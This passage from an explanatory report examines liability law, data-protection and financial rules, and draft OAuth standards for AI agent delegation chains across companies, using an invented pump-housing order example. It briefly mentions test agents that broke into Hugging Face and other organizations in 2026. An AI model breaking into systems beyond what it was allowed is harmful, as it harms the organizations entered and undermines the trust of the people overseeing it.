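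An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying that such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an agent that offers Amazon's goods as part of its own service. It fits less well when a customer already has an Amazon account and wants help using it, because a restaurant doesn't usually choose who picks up a regular customer's order. A rule that always required the platform's consent would also let platforms block some journalism and research. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the appeal, pointed out that journalists and researchers study online platforms with tools that rely on users lending access to their accounts.

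### Does the supplier's consent bind the carrier?

In the pump-housing example, the supplier's sales agent books trucks through the supplier's account with the carrier. If the carrier's terms forbade AI agents, Perplexity's argument would still allow the supplier to use one, because a paying customer may book with any tool it likes. Under Amazon's argument, the supplier would also need the carrier's permission, because the carrier owns the booking system and has to deal with the consequences if an agent reserves 20 trucks and cancels 19.

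Under the Ninth Circuit's rulings, the answer seems to depend on who runs the agent:

| How the agent reaches the carrier | Who probably accesses the carrier's system | Effect of the supplier's consent under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| In a browser like Comet on a supplier employee's computer | The supplier | The agent's maker is probably not liable, even if the carrier objects |
| From the servers of a vendor that runs the agent for the supplier | Perhaps the vendor | Arguably enough until the carrier tells the vendor to stop |
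| From the manufacturer's servers, using a login the supplier has lent to the purchasing agent | Probably the manufacturer | Arguably enough until the carrier tells the manufacturer to stop |

The last two rows apply *Power Ventures* to situations that no court has ruled on. If they are right, the supplier's consent can substitute for the carrier's only until the carrier objects. In longer chains, permission could therefore pass to companies the carrier has never dealt with, unless the carrier finds out and objects.

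A carrier can object only to an agent it knows about. If the manufacturer's agent uses the supplier's login without identifying itself, the carrier sees an ordinary booking from a regular customer. This is the best argument for Amazon's side, and it is stronger between businesses than in consumer shopping, since one faulty agent could tie up trucks that other customers need. But a carrier with an unlimited right to refuse agents could ban the ones that compare its prices with a rival's. A reasonable compromise, which neither Amazon nor Perplexity has asked the courts for, would let the supplier decide what happens with its own orders and money, and let the carrier set limits that protect its system and its other customers, such as a cap on bookings per hour.

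### When everyone has agreed

Even a final judgment would leave many disputes unresolved. If the purchasing agent misreads the buyer's message and orders 4,000 housings instead of 400, the CFAA is unlikely to help settle who pays for the extra 3,600, because nobody entered a computer without permission. The buyer authorized the agent, the supplier accepted its order, and the carrier accepted the booking for a larger truck.

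The appeals court's phrase "the user accesses" does not mean that the user is liable for what the agent does. The judges used the word "tool" to decide who had entered a computer under a criminal law, and wrote that they were not deciding whether Perplexity could escape liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (civil suits over harm). The ruling also offers little guidance on the test agents that broke into Hugging Face and other organizations in 2026, because no customer had sent them. For the surplus housings, the companies would first have to look at their contracts. The carrier's contract is with the supplier, not with the manufacturer whose agent made the mistake.

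## Who is accountable when a delegation chain crosses companies

If the purchasing agent orders too many pump housings by mistake, the manufacturer did at least send the order. A fraudulent order is harder to sort out. Suppose the manufacturer rents its purchasing agent from a software vendor, which stores the agent's tokens. An intruder steals the token for the supplier's portal and uses it to order 400 housings, worth $40,000, for delivery to a warehouse the manufacturer has never used. The supplier's sales agent accepts the token and books a truck. The carrier delivers the housings to the thieves and sends the manufacturer a freight bill for $3,000, which the manufacturer refuses to pay. (These figures, like the others in this example, are invented.)

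Asking who is accountable for the fraud can mean asking who was responsible for preventing the loss, who has to report it, who has to pay for it, or who can prove what happened. The answers may differ because each company had a different chance to stop the fraud and has different contracts and records.

| Party | How it could have prevented the loss | Whom it has a contract with | What it could prove |
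|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's vendor | By protecting the token | Manufacturer | How the token left its systems, if it kept logs |
| Manufacturer | By limiting the addresses its agent's token can use | Vendor and supplier | That none of its staff requested the order |
| Supplier | By comparing the address with the manufacturer's known warehouses | Manufacturer and carrier | Which token placed the order, and from what computer |
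| Carrier | By calling the manufacturer before delivering to a new address | Supplier | What the sales agent booked, and where the truck went |

All four could have prevented the loss, but they were not necessarily all obliged to. Few laws specify how a business must check an order. A contract may do so, and if it doesn't, a court decides afterwards whether the company took reasonable care. After the Drift thefts, the law firm McDermott's alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* advised companies to tell customers in writing how they would announce a change of bank details and how to confirm it. The manufacturer and the supplier could agree on a similar procedure for delivery addresses, which would also give a court a standard to judge them by.

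### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

In law, an agent is a person or organization that acts for someone else, the principal, and can commit the principal to contracts. AI agents do not qualify. US courts often follow the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, and the commentary in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions unexpectedly. A manufacturer that uses an AI purchasing agent therefore probably can't argue that the agent exceeded its authority, as it sometimes could with a human buyer.

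Agency law does apply to the companies in the chain. Under the *Restatement*, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so, and it is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the manufacturer hired a procurement firm, and that firm appointed a subcontractor as its subagent, the manufacturer could hold the firm responsible for the subcontractor's mistakes.

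The freight terms between the supplier and the manufacturer determine whether the supplier acts as the manufacturer's agent when it books a truck. If the supplier books on its own account and includes the cost in its price, it is the carrier's customer and owes the $3,000. Here the carrier bills the manufacturer, so the supplier is probably booking on the manufacturer's behalf. The manufacturer never authorized this booking, but the carrier has two other arguments.

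The carrier can argue that the supplier had apparent authority to act for the manufacturer. A principal has to honour a deal if its own conduct gave the other side reason to believe the agent was authorised to make it. The carrier's case is fairly good if the manufacturer paid for the supplier's last 50 bookings without complaint, though the unfamiliar warehouse weakens it. If that argument fails, the carrier can claim against the supplier, because a company that claims to act for another normally guarantees that it has the authority to do so. The supplier would have to compensate the carrier even though it believed the order was genuine.

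### Contracts that no person has read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, allows software to make contracts. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody at either company knew about it. The federal E-Sign Act also recognizes these contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

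Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. A misread order for 4,000 housings came from the manufacturer's own software, so it probably counts as the manufacturer's order, whereas the intruder's order does not. UETA lets a party prove attribution by showing how well a security procedure works, so the supplier can use the valid token as evidence that the intruder's order was genuine, but the manufacturer can answer with evidence that the token was stolen.

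A company can sometimes escape a contract it made by mistake, such as when the other side had reason to know of the mistake. That rule is hard to apply when nobody on the other side read the order. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The majority considered what the programmer of the software that profited had known, and held that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades. Under that test, the supplier could probably enforce the order for 4,000 housings unless its programmers had set out to profit from such errors.

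### Liability caps and indemnities

Companies can change many of these default rules by contract. Software vendors commonly cap their liability, often at a year's fees, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Contracts may also contain an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from specified events, such as claims after a data breach.

Suppose the manufacturer agrees to cover the supplier's and carrier's losses, which total $43,000. If its contract with the vendor caps claims at one year's fees ($12,000), the manufacturer has to absorb the remaining $31,000, even though the vendor lost the token.

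A customer's losses can far exceed the supplier's liability under their contract. Delta Air Lines put its losses from a faulty CrowdStrike software update in July 2024 at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. Courts do not always enforce such limits, particularly in cases of gross negligence, and in 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta's gross negligence claim go ahead.

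Clorox is suing its contractor Cognizant for $380 million over a 2023 cyberattack, accusing it of giving employees' passwords to hackers who had merely asked for them. In March 2026, a California judge dismissed the intentional misrepresentation claim but let most of the suit proceed (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*).

Liability caps have a reasonable purpose. A vendor that charges $12,000 a year cannot promise to replace every truckload its customers might lose, and without a cap it would have to charge careful customers for the risks that careless ones take. But a cap normally binds only the companies that agreed to it, so the vendor's cap would not limit any valid claim the supplier or the carrier had against the vendor.

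### Personal data in the chain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has detailed rules for chains of companies, but only where they handle personal data. The controller decides why and how to use the data. Processors handle it on the controller's behalf and may hire sub-processors. In the example, the manufacturer is the controller of its buyers' names and login records, and the agent's vendor is a processor.

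Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor needs the controller's written permission to hire a sub-processor. If the permission is general, the processor must tell the controller about each planned addition and give it a chance to object. In either case, the processor must impose the same data-protection obligations on the sub-processor, and it remains fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them. This resembles the agency-law rule for subagents.

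Salesloft has used such notices to announce new sub-processors for its products, including Drift. It added the service Confluent Cloud Kafka on February 9, 2026, and another company's chatbot, Ada, on March 20. Drift's customers could learn about both companies from the notices, but those that object to a sub-processor may have little choice except to stop using the product.

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and the controller then has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. The controller's deadline starts when it becomes aware of the breach, so a slow processor can delay the report without causing the controller to miss its deadline.

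US state laws also generally leave notification to the company whose records the intruders took. AppFolio, which makes software for the real estate industry, used Salesloft as a vendor. In a letter dated October 6, 2025 (Hoffman 2025, *Incident Notification*), AppFolio's lawyer told Iowa's attorney general that the company had learned of the Salesloft incident on August 22, 45 days earlier.

These rules require notice to regulators, customers and the people whose data an intruder has taken. None clearly requires anyone to warn the carrier that a stolen token is in use, even though the carrier could still stop the truck.

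Under Article 82 of the GDPR, someone harmed by a violation can claim compensation from a controller or processor, including for non-financial harm. A processor is liable only if it broke the GDPR's rules for processors or disregarded the controller's lawful instructions. If several companies were involved in the same processing and are responsible for the harm, each is liable to the victim for the whole amount, and a company that pays can recover the others' shares from them. To escape liability, a company has to prove that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm.

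That would help a buyer whose personal details the intruder misused, but it probably would not help the supplier recover its housings or the carrier its freight charge, because the GDPR protects individuals' data. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that France's data-protection regulator has published a note on AI agents and the British and Spanish regulators have also commented on them.

### Financial firms and their suppliers

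The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers financial firms and their technology suppliers. If the buyer were a bank ordering card readers through an outside vendor's agent, it would remain fully responsible for meeting its regulatory obligations. It would have to keep a register of its technology contracts and consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the service properly.

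DORA also has a much shorter reporting deadline than the GDPR. A bank must make its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. European supervisors can inspect technology suppliers they have designated as critical.

DORA therefore gives regulators more information about a chain than most laws do, but it does not specify who compensates the supplier or the carrier. It also does not cover a chain like the one in the example, which includes no financial firm.

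### When faulty software counts as a defective product

The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A product can be defective because its cybersecurity is inadequate. A hacker's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, and the manufacturer cannot limit this liability by contract.

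However, only individuals can claim for their own losses under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used exclusively for work, and to data used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not create liability under it, though national law may provide a remedy.

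The supplier therefore can't use the directive to recover the housings, and the carrier can't use it to recover its unpaid bill. The directive could apply if someone got hurt. For example, if a defect in the sales agent caused it to understate the weight of a load and the truck overturned, the injured driver might have a claim against the agent's manufacturer.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but it dropped the proposal in 2025.

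### Lawsuits after the Salesloft breach

In October 2025, plaintiffs filed a proposed class action against Salesloft and AppFolio in a federal court in Georgia. The complaint alleges that the August breach exposed the personal information of more than 72,000 people who had done business with AppFolio's real estate customers (Caulder, 2025, *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*). These people dealt with a real estate company, which used AppFolio, which used Salesloft. They had even less say in the choice of Salesloft than Cloudflare's customers did. It is unclear how far the case has progressed.

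Others blamed Salesforce, which stored the stolen records. Security Boulevard reported in September 2025 that almost two dozen plaintiffs had sued over compromised third-party applications, arguing that Salesforce should have secured its platform better. But many of the lawsuits involving Salesforce concern a separate series of thefts in 2025, in which attackers tricked customers' employees into giving them access. Coverage often groups these thefts with the Drift thefts, although the legal arguments may be quite different.

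One of those plaintiffs, Malcolm Scott, sued Salesforce over the loss of data about more than 1.1 million customers of the insurer Farmers. Scott described the breach as "hub-and-spoke", with Salesforce as the hub and its clients as the spokes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce Sued Over Data Breach Affecting 1.1 Million or More* (2025). On this theory, a company that connects many others is responsible for a weakness that affects all of them.

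A panel of federal judges refused to combine 41 lawsuits against Salesforce and its customers (*Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer*, Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, 2025). The panel reasoned that attackers had deceived each customer separately, so each case would depend on which employee the attackers had approached and what precautions that customer had taken. Most of the complaints did not mention Salesforce. The panel did combine the cases against the credit bureau TransUnion, because they all arose from one breach.

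The panel contrasted the attacks on individual customers with "an exploit of Salesforce itself with downstream consequences". The Drift thefts are closer to the second, except that the common source was Salesloft. People suing over Drift would have a better argument for hearing their cases together, since they would all need to know how intruders got into Salesloft's GitHub account and took the tokens.

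In January 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley consolidated 13 suits against Salesforce in Northern California, according to Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). The court's page for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation* (Northern District of California) shows that Salesforce asked on May 22 for the combined complaint to be dismissed and that a hearing was set for October 29. As of late May, the court had not ruled on whether the claims could proceed.

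A separate lawsuit blames a customer instead. Adriana Winkler sued the fashion house Louis Vuitton in January 2026, alleging that it ignored Salesforce's March 2025 warning about fraudulent phone calls. *Salesforce Data Breach Was ‘Highly Preventable’, Louis Vuitton Lawsuit Claims* (Martin, 2026) reports that the warning listed five precautions, which Louis Vuitton allegedly failed to take. A provider's warning can become evidence against its customers. This seems fair where customers could have acted on the warning, but customers could not have protected the tokens that Salesloft held.

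### When there is no contract

The carrier has no contract with the vendor that lost the token. It could sue for negligence, but it would first have to show that the vendor owed it a duty of care. US courts are reluctant to recognize such a duty when the loss is purely financial, as the carrier's unpaid bill is, partly because one mistake can cost a very large number of businesses money. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove residents out of the area.

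People whose personal data is exposed have had somewhat more success. A breach of Accellion's file-transfer software exposed data about people who had no direct dealings with the company. In October 2024 a federal court in California let them pursue a negligence claim, finding it plausible that Accellion owed them a duty of care, according to Inside Class Actions' *California federal court finds plaintiffs plausibly alleged that cloud solution company owed* (2024). The judge later let the case proceed as a class action, but only for nominal damages (a token sum), and then refused to widen that order, according to Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit*.

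The cloud company Snowflake also failed to get negligence claims by non-customers dismissed. Intruders had taken data belonging to at least 165 organizations that used Snowflake, including the Los Angeles school district. In October 2025, a federal judge in Montana let parents and students from Los Angeles continue their suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025). Neither of these early rulings found that the company had been negligent.

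A victim with a good legal argument may still sue in a court that has no jurisdiction over the defendant. A breach at Episource, a company that works for health insurers and providers, affected more than 5.4 million people. In January 2026 a federal court in California dismissed most of the plaintiffs and released many of Episource's customers from the suit because it had no jurisdiction over those customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Episource Data Breach Class Action Gets Significantly Narrowed* (2026). A chain of agents could easily include companies in several countries, which would make this problem worse.

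The carrier's best option is therefore still to claim from the supplier, which it knows and has a contract with. The supplier can then try to recover from the manufacturer, and the manufacturer from its vendor. This works if each contract passes on the full loss. If a contract has a low liability cap or a company goes bankrupt, the claims stop there. Vercel, for example, had no purchase contract with Context.ai through which to pass on its customers' claims.

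### Who should bear the loss?

One proposal is to make the deployer, the company that puts an agent to work, liable for the agent's actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal similarly held the airline liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

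Deployers choose what an agent may do, and outsiders can usually identify them. But in the example, the manufacturer's agent never placed the order, so making the manufacturer pay would punish it for the vendor's failure. The manufacturer's choice of vendor could be a reason to hold it liable and let it recover its money by contract, but with a $12,000 cap, it would recover less than a third of what it paid.

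Another proposal would put liability on the agent's provider. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 for holding developers of advanced AI strictly liable, meaning without proof of negligence, for certain harms. Weil was mainly concerned with catastrophes, but there is also a case for provider liability in ordinary fraud, because the provider stores the tokens, can detect attacks across many customers and can spread the cost through its prices.

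Making providers liable for all losses could bankrupt them after a single theft, even though they do not control every permission their customers grant. If intruders used one vendor's tokens to defraud 700 customers of $43,000 each, the losses would total $30.1 million, compared with $8.4 million in annual fees. Compulsory insurance would help compensate victims, but customers would ultimately bear the cost. A more limited rule would make providers liable for what they control, such as storing tokens safely, and deployers liable for giving agents unnecessary permissions.

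A third approach makes the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply pay for it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). It is related to a formula that Judge Learned Hand used in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Under Hand's formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

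Suppose one in 2,000 orders to a new address is fraudulent, with an average loss of $43,000, so the expected loss is $21.50 per order. A phone call by the carrier costs $5, and an automatic address check by the supplier costs 10 cents. If either would stop the fraud, each is worthwhile under Hand's formula, but under Calabresi's approach the supplier would bear the loss because its check is much cheaper.

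Courts rarely have such neat figures, and companies need to know in advance which checks to make. Legislation can give them more certainty. US law on bank transfers, for instance, divides the risk of fraudulent payment orders. If a business and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the business usually bears the loss. The business can avoid the loss by proving that the thief did not gain access through its people or systems.

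A comparable rule for agents could put the loss on the manufacturer if the supplier had made the agreed checks, and on the supplier if it had not. This would encourage companies to agree on checks before connecting their agents. But the carrier may not have agreed on checks with the manufacturer, so the law would still need a default rule for companies that have no contract with each other.

Liability can also be shared, as it is under Article 82 of the GDPR. The victim could then claim the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. One objection is that victims would pursue the richest company even if it was only slightly at fault, and that company might be unable to recover anything from a bankrupt vendor.

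Shared liability can burden companies with a bankrupt vendor's share of the damages, but somebody has to bear that loss, and the companies that chose to work with the vendor are better placed to plan for it than an outsider. They can check the vendor's finances or require insurance. Shared liability seems the best default for victims outside the chain, as long as it covers only companies that failed to take reasonable care. Within the chain, the companies could agree that whichever one can prevent the harm at the lowest cost will pay most of the damages.

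In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind warn that as chains lengthen, each agent may pass on a request without questioning it. They argue that actions that are hard to undo, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, require stricter "liability firebreaks" than drafting an email. In the pump-housing chain, the supplier could let agents arrange an order on their own but require one company to accept responsibility before the truck leaves. That would delay some genuine orders, so it makes most sense for expensive goods or new addresses.

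### Singapore's framework

On January 22, 2026, Singapore published voluntary guidance for companies that use AI agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's own notice. As Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) summarizes it, the guidance covers four areas:

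- assessing and limiting risks in advance
- making people meaningfully accountable
- using technical controls
- enabling the people who use agents to act responsibly

Companies should allocate responsibilities clearly, decide when a person must approve an action, and consider how a failure in one system could affect others, according to JD Supra's *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* (2026). The manufacturer, for example, could name an employee responsible for the purchasing agent and require that person's approval for any new delivery address. This rule would not stop the intruder unless the supplier also refused orders that lacked the approval.

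Singapore's May 20 update to its agentic AI framework added practices and case studies on subjects including systems with several agents and agents from other companies. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the update also addresses automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. If this bias isn't addressed, an employee could be formally accountable for approving orders without actually reviewing them.

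Voluntary guidance can't make a vendor in another country compensate anyone, which is its main weakness. Its supporters can reasonably reply that it gives companies a starting point for their contracts, and that a court could use it as evidence of what reasonable care involves. The guidance would be most useful for deciding who had to prevent the harm, which most of the other rules leave open until something has gone wrong.

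### NIST and the problem of proof

Any division of liability depends on evidence. Surapani and colleagues argue that every important action by an agent should be traceable to a person, within what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably met all three conditions. In the fraudulent purchase, the carrier can trace the booking only as far as the supplier, while the evidence of the theft may be in the vendor's logs.

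NIST is planning a project on identity for AI agents that would test existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, with commercial products and produce a practical guide. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asked for public comments on what the project should cover. Its questions included how one party can prove that it is acting on behalf of another, how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and how to link an agent's action to a person's approval so that the person cannot later deny having given it (non-repudiation).

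NIST received more than 600 formal responses but had still not begun the demonstration when the programme for a November conference session described it as "planned" (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). The first stage will concentrate on agents used within organizations, which are easier to control, and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. That is a sensible place to start, and the manufacturer could use the results to manage its own purchasing agent, but the carrier needs to know about agents at companies it doesn't control.

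Non-repudiation could also hurt a company whose credential is stolen. If the intruder places an order with the manufacturer's genuine credential, a tamper-proof log will record the order in the manufacturer's name. The supplier could then argue that the manufacturer had no right to deny it. To prevent this, the companies would need to treat the record as evidence only that someone used the credential, and let the manufacturer show that someone else did.

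## Carrying and checking delegation across companies

When the supplier's sales agent books a truck, the carrier normally sees only the supplier's token. Several standards and proposals would let the request also carry the names of the buyer and the purchasing agent, along with limits on what each agent may do. Most of them come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) cites a count of more than 70 drafts proposed to the IETF's OAuth group alone.

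### Trading one token for another

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange lets a program trade a token it has received for one that suits its next call. Jones and colleagues published it in January 2020, and it is still a Proposed Standard, the first formal stage of an internet standard.

Suppose the purchasing agent's token names both the buyer and the agent. It works at the supplier but not at the carrier, so the sales agent needs a different token:

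1. The sales agent sends the purchasing agent's token to the supplier's authorization server, together with a token that identifies the sales agent itself. It asks for permission to book trucks and names the carrier's booking service as the place where it will use the new token.
2. The server validates both tokens. The purchasing agent's token can include a statement of who else may act for the buyer, and the server can check whether the sales agent is on it.
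3. If the server agrees, it issues a new token and decides what that token permits and when it expires.
4. The sales agent attaches the new token to its booking request, and the carrier checks it.

The server should also make the sales agent log in before the exchange. The standard lets each company decide whether to require this, but Jones and colleagues warn that without it, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

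A simplified version of the new token looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "buyer",
  "aud": "carrier's booking service",
  "scope": "book-truck",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sales agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing agent" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" is the subject, the person whose authority the agents are using. "Aud" is the service that may accept the token. The outer "act" identifies the current actor, and the "act" inside it identifies an earlier one. Each additional agent in the chain would add a layer, with the earliest agent in the innermost. A real token also includes its issuer and expiry time, and the issuer usually signs it.

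Under the standard, the carrier must base its decision on the main part of the token and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the carrier can log the purchasing agent's name but should not accept or refuse the booking because of it.

The rule makes sense for acceptance because the supplier's server wrote the whole history, and nothing in the token comes from the purchasing agent. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), a later proposal, points out that the recipient depends on the current issuer to have preserved the chain faithfully. If the carrier gave better terms to anyone whose token mentioned a trusted manufacturer, a dishonest supplier could add that manufacturer's name.

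The standard's treatment of earlier actors is harder to defend for refusals. If the manufacturer announces that its purchasing agent has been compromised, the carrier may see that agent's name in a token and still have no basis in the standard for refusing the booking. Letting the carrier be stricter because of an earlier actor would carry little risk of abuse, since a supplier gains nothing by adding a name that gets its own booking refused.

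### Crossing into another company's systems

Token exchange alone is enough only if the carrier accepts tokens from the supplier's server. A carrier may prefer to issue every token for its own systems. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe a way to do this in six steps:

1. The sales agent finds the carrier's authorization server.
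2. It asks the supplier's authorization server to exchange its token for a grant, a signed statement addressed to the carrier's server.
3. The supplier's server checks the request and signs the grant.
4. The sales agent presents the grant to the carrier's server.
5. The carrier's server verifies the supplier's signature, checks that the grant is meant for it, and issues an access token under its own rules.
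6. The sales agent uses that token to book the truck.

The two companies have to set up trust between their servers beforehand, typically by giving the carrier the supplier's public key. The grant is a bearer token, so the draft suggests keeping it short-lived, accepting it only once, or making the sales agent log in when presenting it. In the draft's examples, the grant and the access token each last one minute.

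The draft also advises the carrier's server against issuing a refresh token, which would let the sales agent renew its access without going back to the supplier's server. Without one, the agent has to ask the supplier's server for a new grant once its access token and grant have expired. If the supplier has revoked the agent's access by then, the agent loses its access to the carrier too.

Identity chaining doesn't guarantee that the buyer's name reaches the carrier. Either server may add, change or remove information. The carrier's server must also refuse a request if it cannot identify the subject, which could happen here because the carrier has never dealt with the buyer. The supplier's server could avoid a refusal by naming the supplier's own account as the subject, but then the carrier learns no more than it does today. The draft also doesn't define a format for the information that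 the servers pass on, so two companies could both follow it and still lose track of the purchasing agent.

The IETF has approved identity chaining as a Proposed Standard, but as of late October 2026, an editor had not yet prepared the text by Schwenkschuster and colleagues for publication.

### Giving the manufacturer a say

When the buyer approves the purchasing agent on the supplier's consent screen, the manufacturer's identity provider does not see the connection. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) adapts identity chaining so that the identity provider must approve the connection first. The purchasing agent sends the identity provider the buyer's login statement and names the supplier. If the manufacturer's policy allows the connection, the identity provider signs a grant, which the agent takes to the supplier's authorization server. That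 server already accepts the identity provider's logins, but it still decides what access to give.

The manufacturer can then approve and stop its agents' connections in one place. But the buyer no longer sees a consent screen at the supplier, so a mistake in the manufacturer's policy could affect every employee without any of them noticing. The supplier would also have to stop accepting ordinary user consent, or employees could keep using it to connect agents.

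The identity provider's signing key also becomes more valuable to a thief, because it can now sign grants for agents as well as logins for people. The draft limits this danger by having the agent prove its own identity to the supplier's server, so a thief with the signing key would also need the agent's credential.

This grant covers a single step, so the supplier cannot reuse it at the carrier. The draft also leaves to later work how a grant should name an agent separately from the user. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived proof that would extend the chain, but mainly between services that use the same identity provider, which a manufacturer's supplier and carrier often won't.

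An IETF working group has adopted the identity-assertion grant but has not finished it. Drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them, and the May 2026 version was set to expire on November 22.

### Signed records of each step

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) aims to give the carrier evidence of who delegated what. The nested names in an ordinary token do not show what limits applied at each step, and the agents leave no proof that they delegated anything. Token exchange also provides no way to pause and ask the user.

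The draft adds a list of delegation records to the token. If the supplier had a separate shipping agent that booked its trucks, the carrier might receive two:

| | Earlier record | Latest record |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated by | Purchasing agent | Sales agent |
| Delegated to | Sales agent | Shipping agent |
| Permission | Supply 400 housings and arrange delivery | Book one truck |
| Time | 10:00 | 10:15 |

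The authorization server must sign each record. The draft recommends that the delegating agent also sign it with its own key, so that a compromised server can't invent a delegation and the agent can't later deny a real one. The carrier checks that the signatures are valid, the timestamps are in order, and no delegation expanded the permission. It also checks that the agent receiving the permission in one record is the agent passing it on in the next. The work is still early, and in the June version that last check compares the wrong fields and would reject the draft's own two-step example.

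The signatures are also less independent than they look once the records cross a company boundary. One part of the draft has the recipient verify each record with the key of the server that first signed it, but another has each company's server re-sign the records it receives, so that the recipient needs only one key. With re-signing, the supplier's server replaces the manufacturer's signature on the purchasing agent's record before the carrier receives it, so the carrier has to trust the supplier that the manufacturer signed the record. The purchasing agent's own signature could survive the re-signing, but the draft makes it optional.

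Liu and colleagues propose that the server normally ask the user before a delegation that goes to a new agent, involves something risky or crosses into another company, unless an earlier approval or agreement covers it. This would keep the buyer informed but add to the requests that South expects people to approve by reflex.

As of July 2026, no IETF working group had adopted the draft by Liu and colleagues. Its first version expires on December 8.

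### Rival designs

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes six ways to record a delegation chain, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. *OAuth Actor Receipts* adds separately signed evidence about earlier steps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a more basic need by defining a consistent way to record who is acting for whom across different kinds of token, which existing standards lack.

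The design by Liu and colleagues records the most, because it includes the limits as well as the names, but it also makes the largest tokens. They estimate that each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five would add 2.5 to 5 kilobytes. Web servers that relay requests commonly limit the part of a request that carries the token to 8 kilobytes. A trial between working companies would be more informative than these estimates. The token could instead contain a link to the full list, but the carrier would then have to fetch the list for each booking.

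Prasad and colleagues do more to protect secrets, but they offer six options, so two partners could easily choose different ones. McGuinness's profile requires the least of companies and would be useful under any of the other designs, but it wouldn't prove that earlier agents took part.

| Mechanism | What the carrier could learn | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The buyer and every agent, on the supplier's word | Proposed Standard since January 2020 |
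| Identity chaining | Whatever the companies' servers pass on | Approved, but not yet published in late October 2026 |
| Identity-assertion grant | Nothing directly, since it covers the manufacturer's connection to the supplier | Working-group draft, May 2026 |
| Signed delegation records (Liu and colleagues) | Who delegated what to whom, and when | Individual draft, June 2026 |
| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | All or part of the chain | Draft, June 2026 |

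### Limits that travel with the token

A record of a delegation does not make it safe, so the drafts also limit what a passed-on token can do.

**Scope.** Liu and colleagues bar an agent from passing on broader permissions than it received. If the purchasing agent may order up to 500 housings, the sales agent can't pass on permission to order 1,000. Under Jones and colleagues' rules, a request that lists several permissions and several services asks for every permission at every service. If the sales agent requests one token to book trucks at the carrier and read stock levels at a warehouse, it also asks to read the carrier's records and make bookings at the warehouse. Requesting two separate tokens would avoid these two extra permissions.

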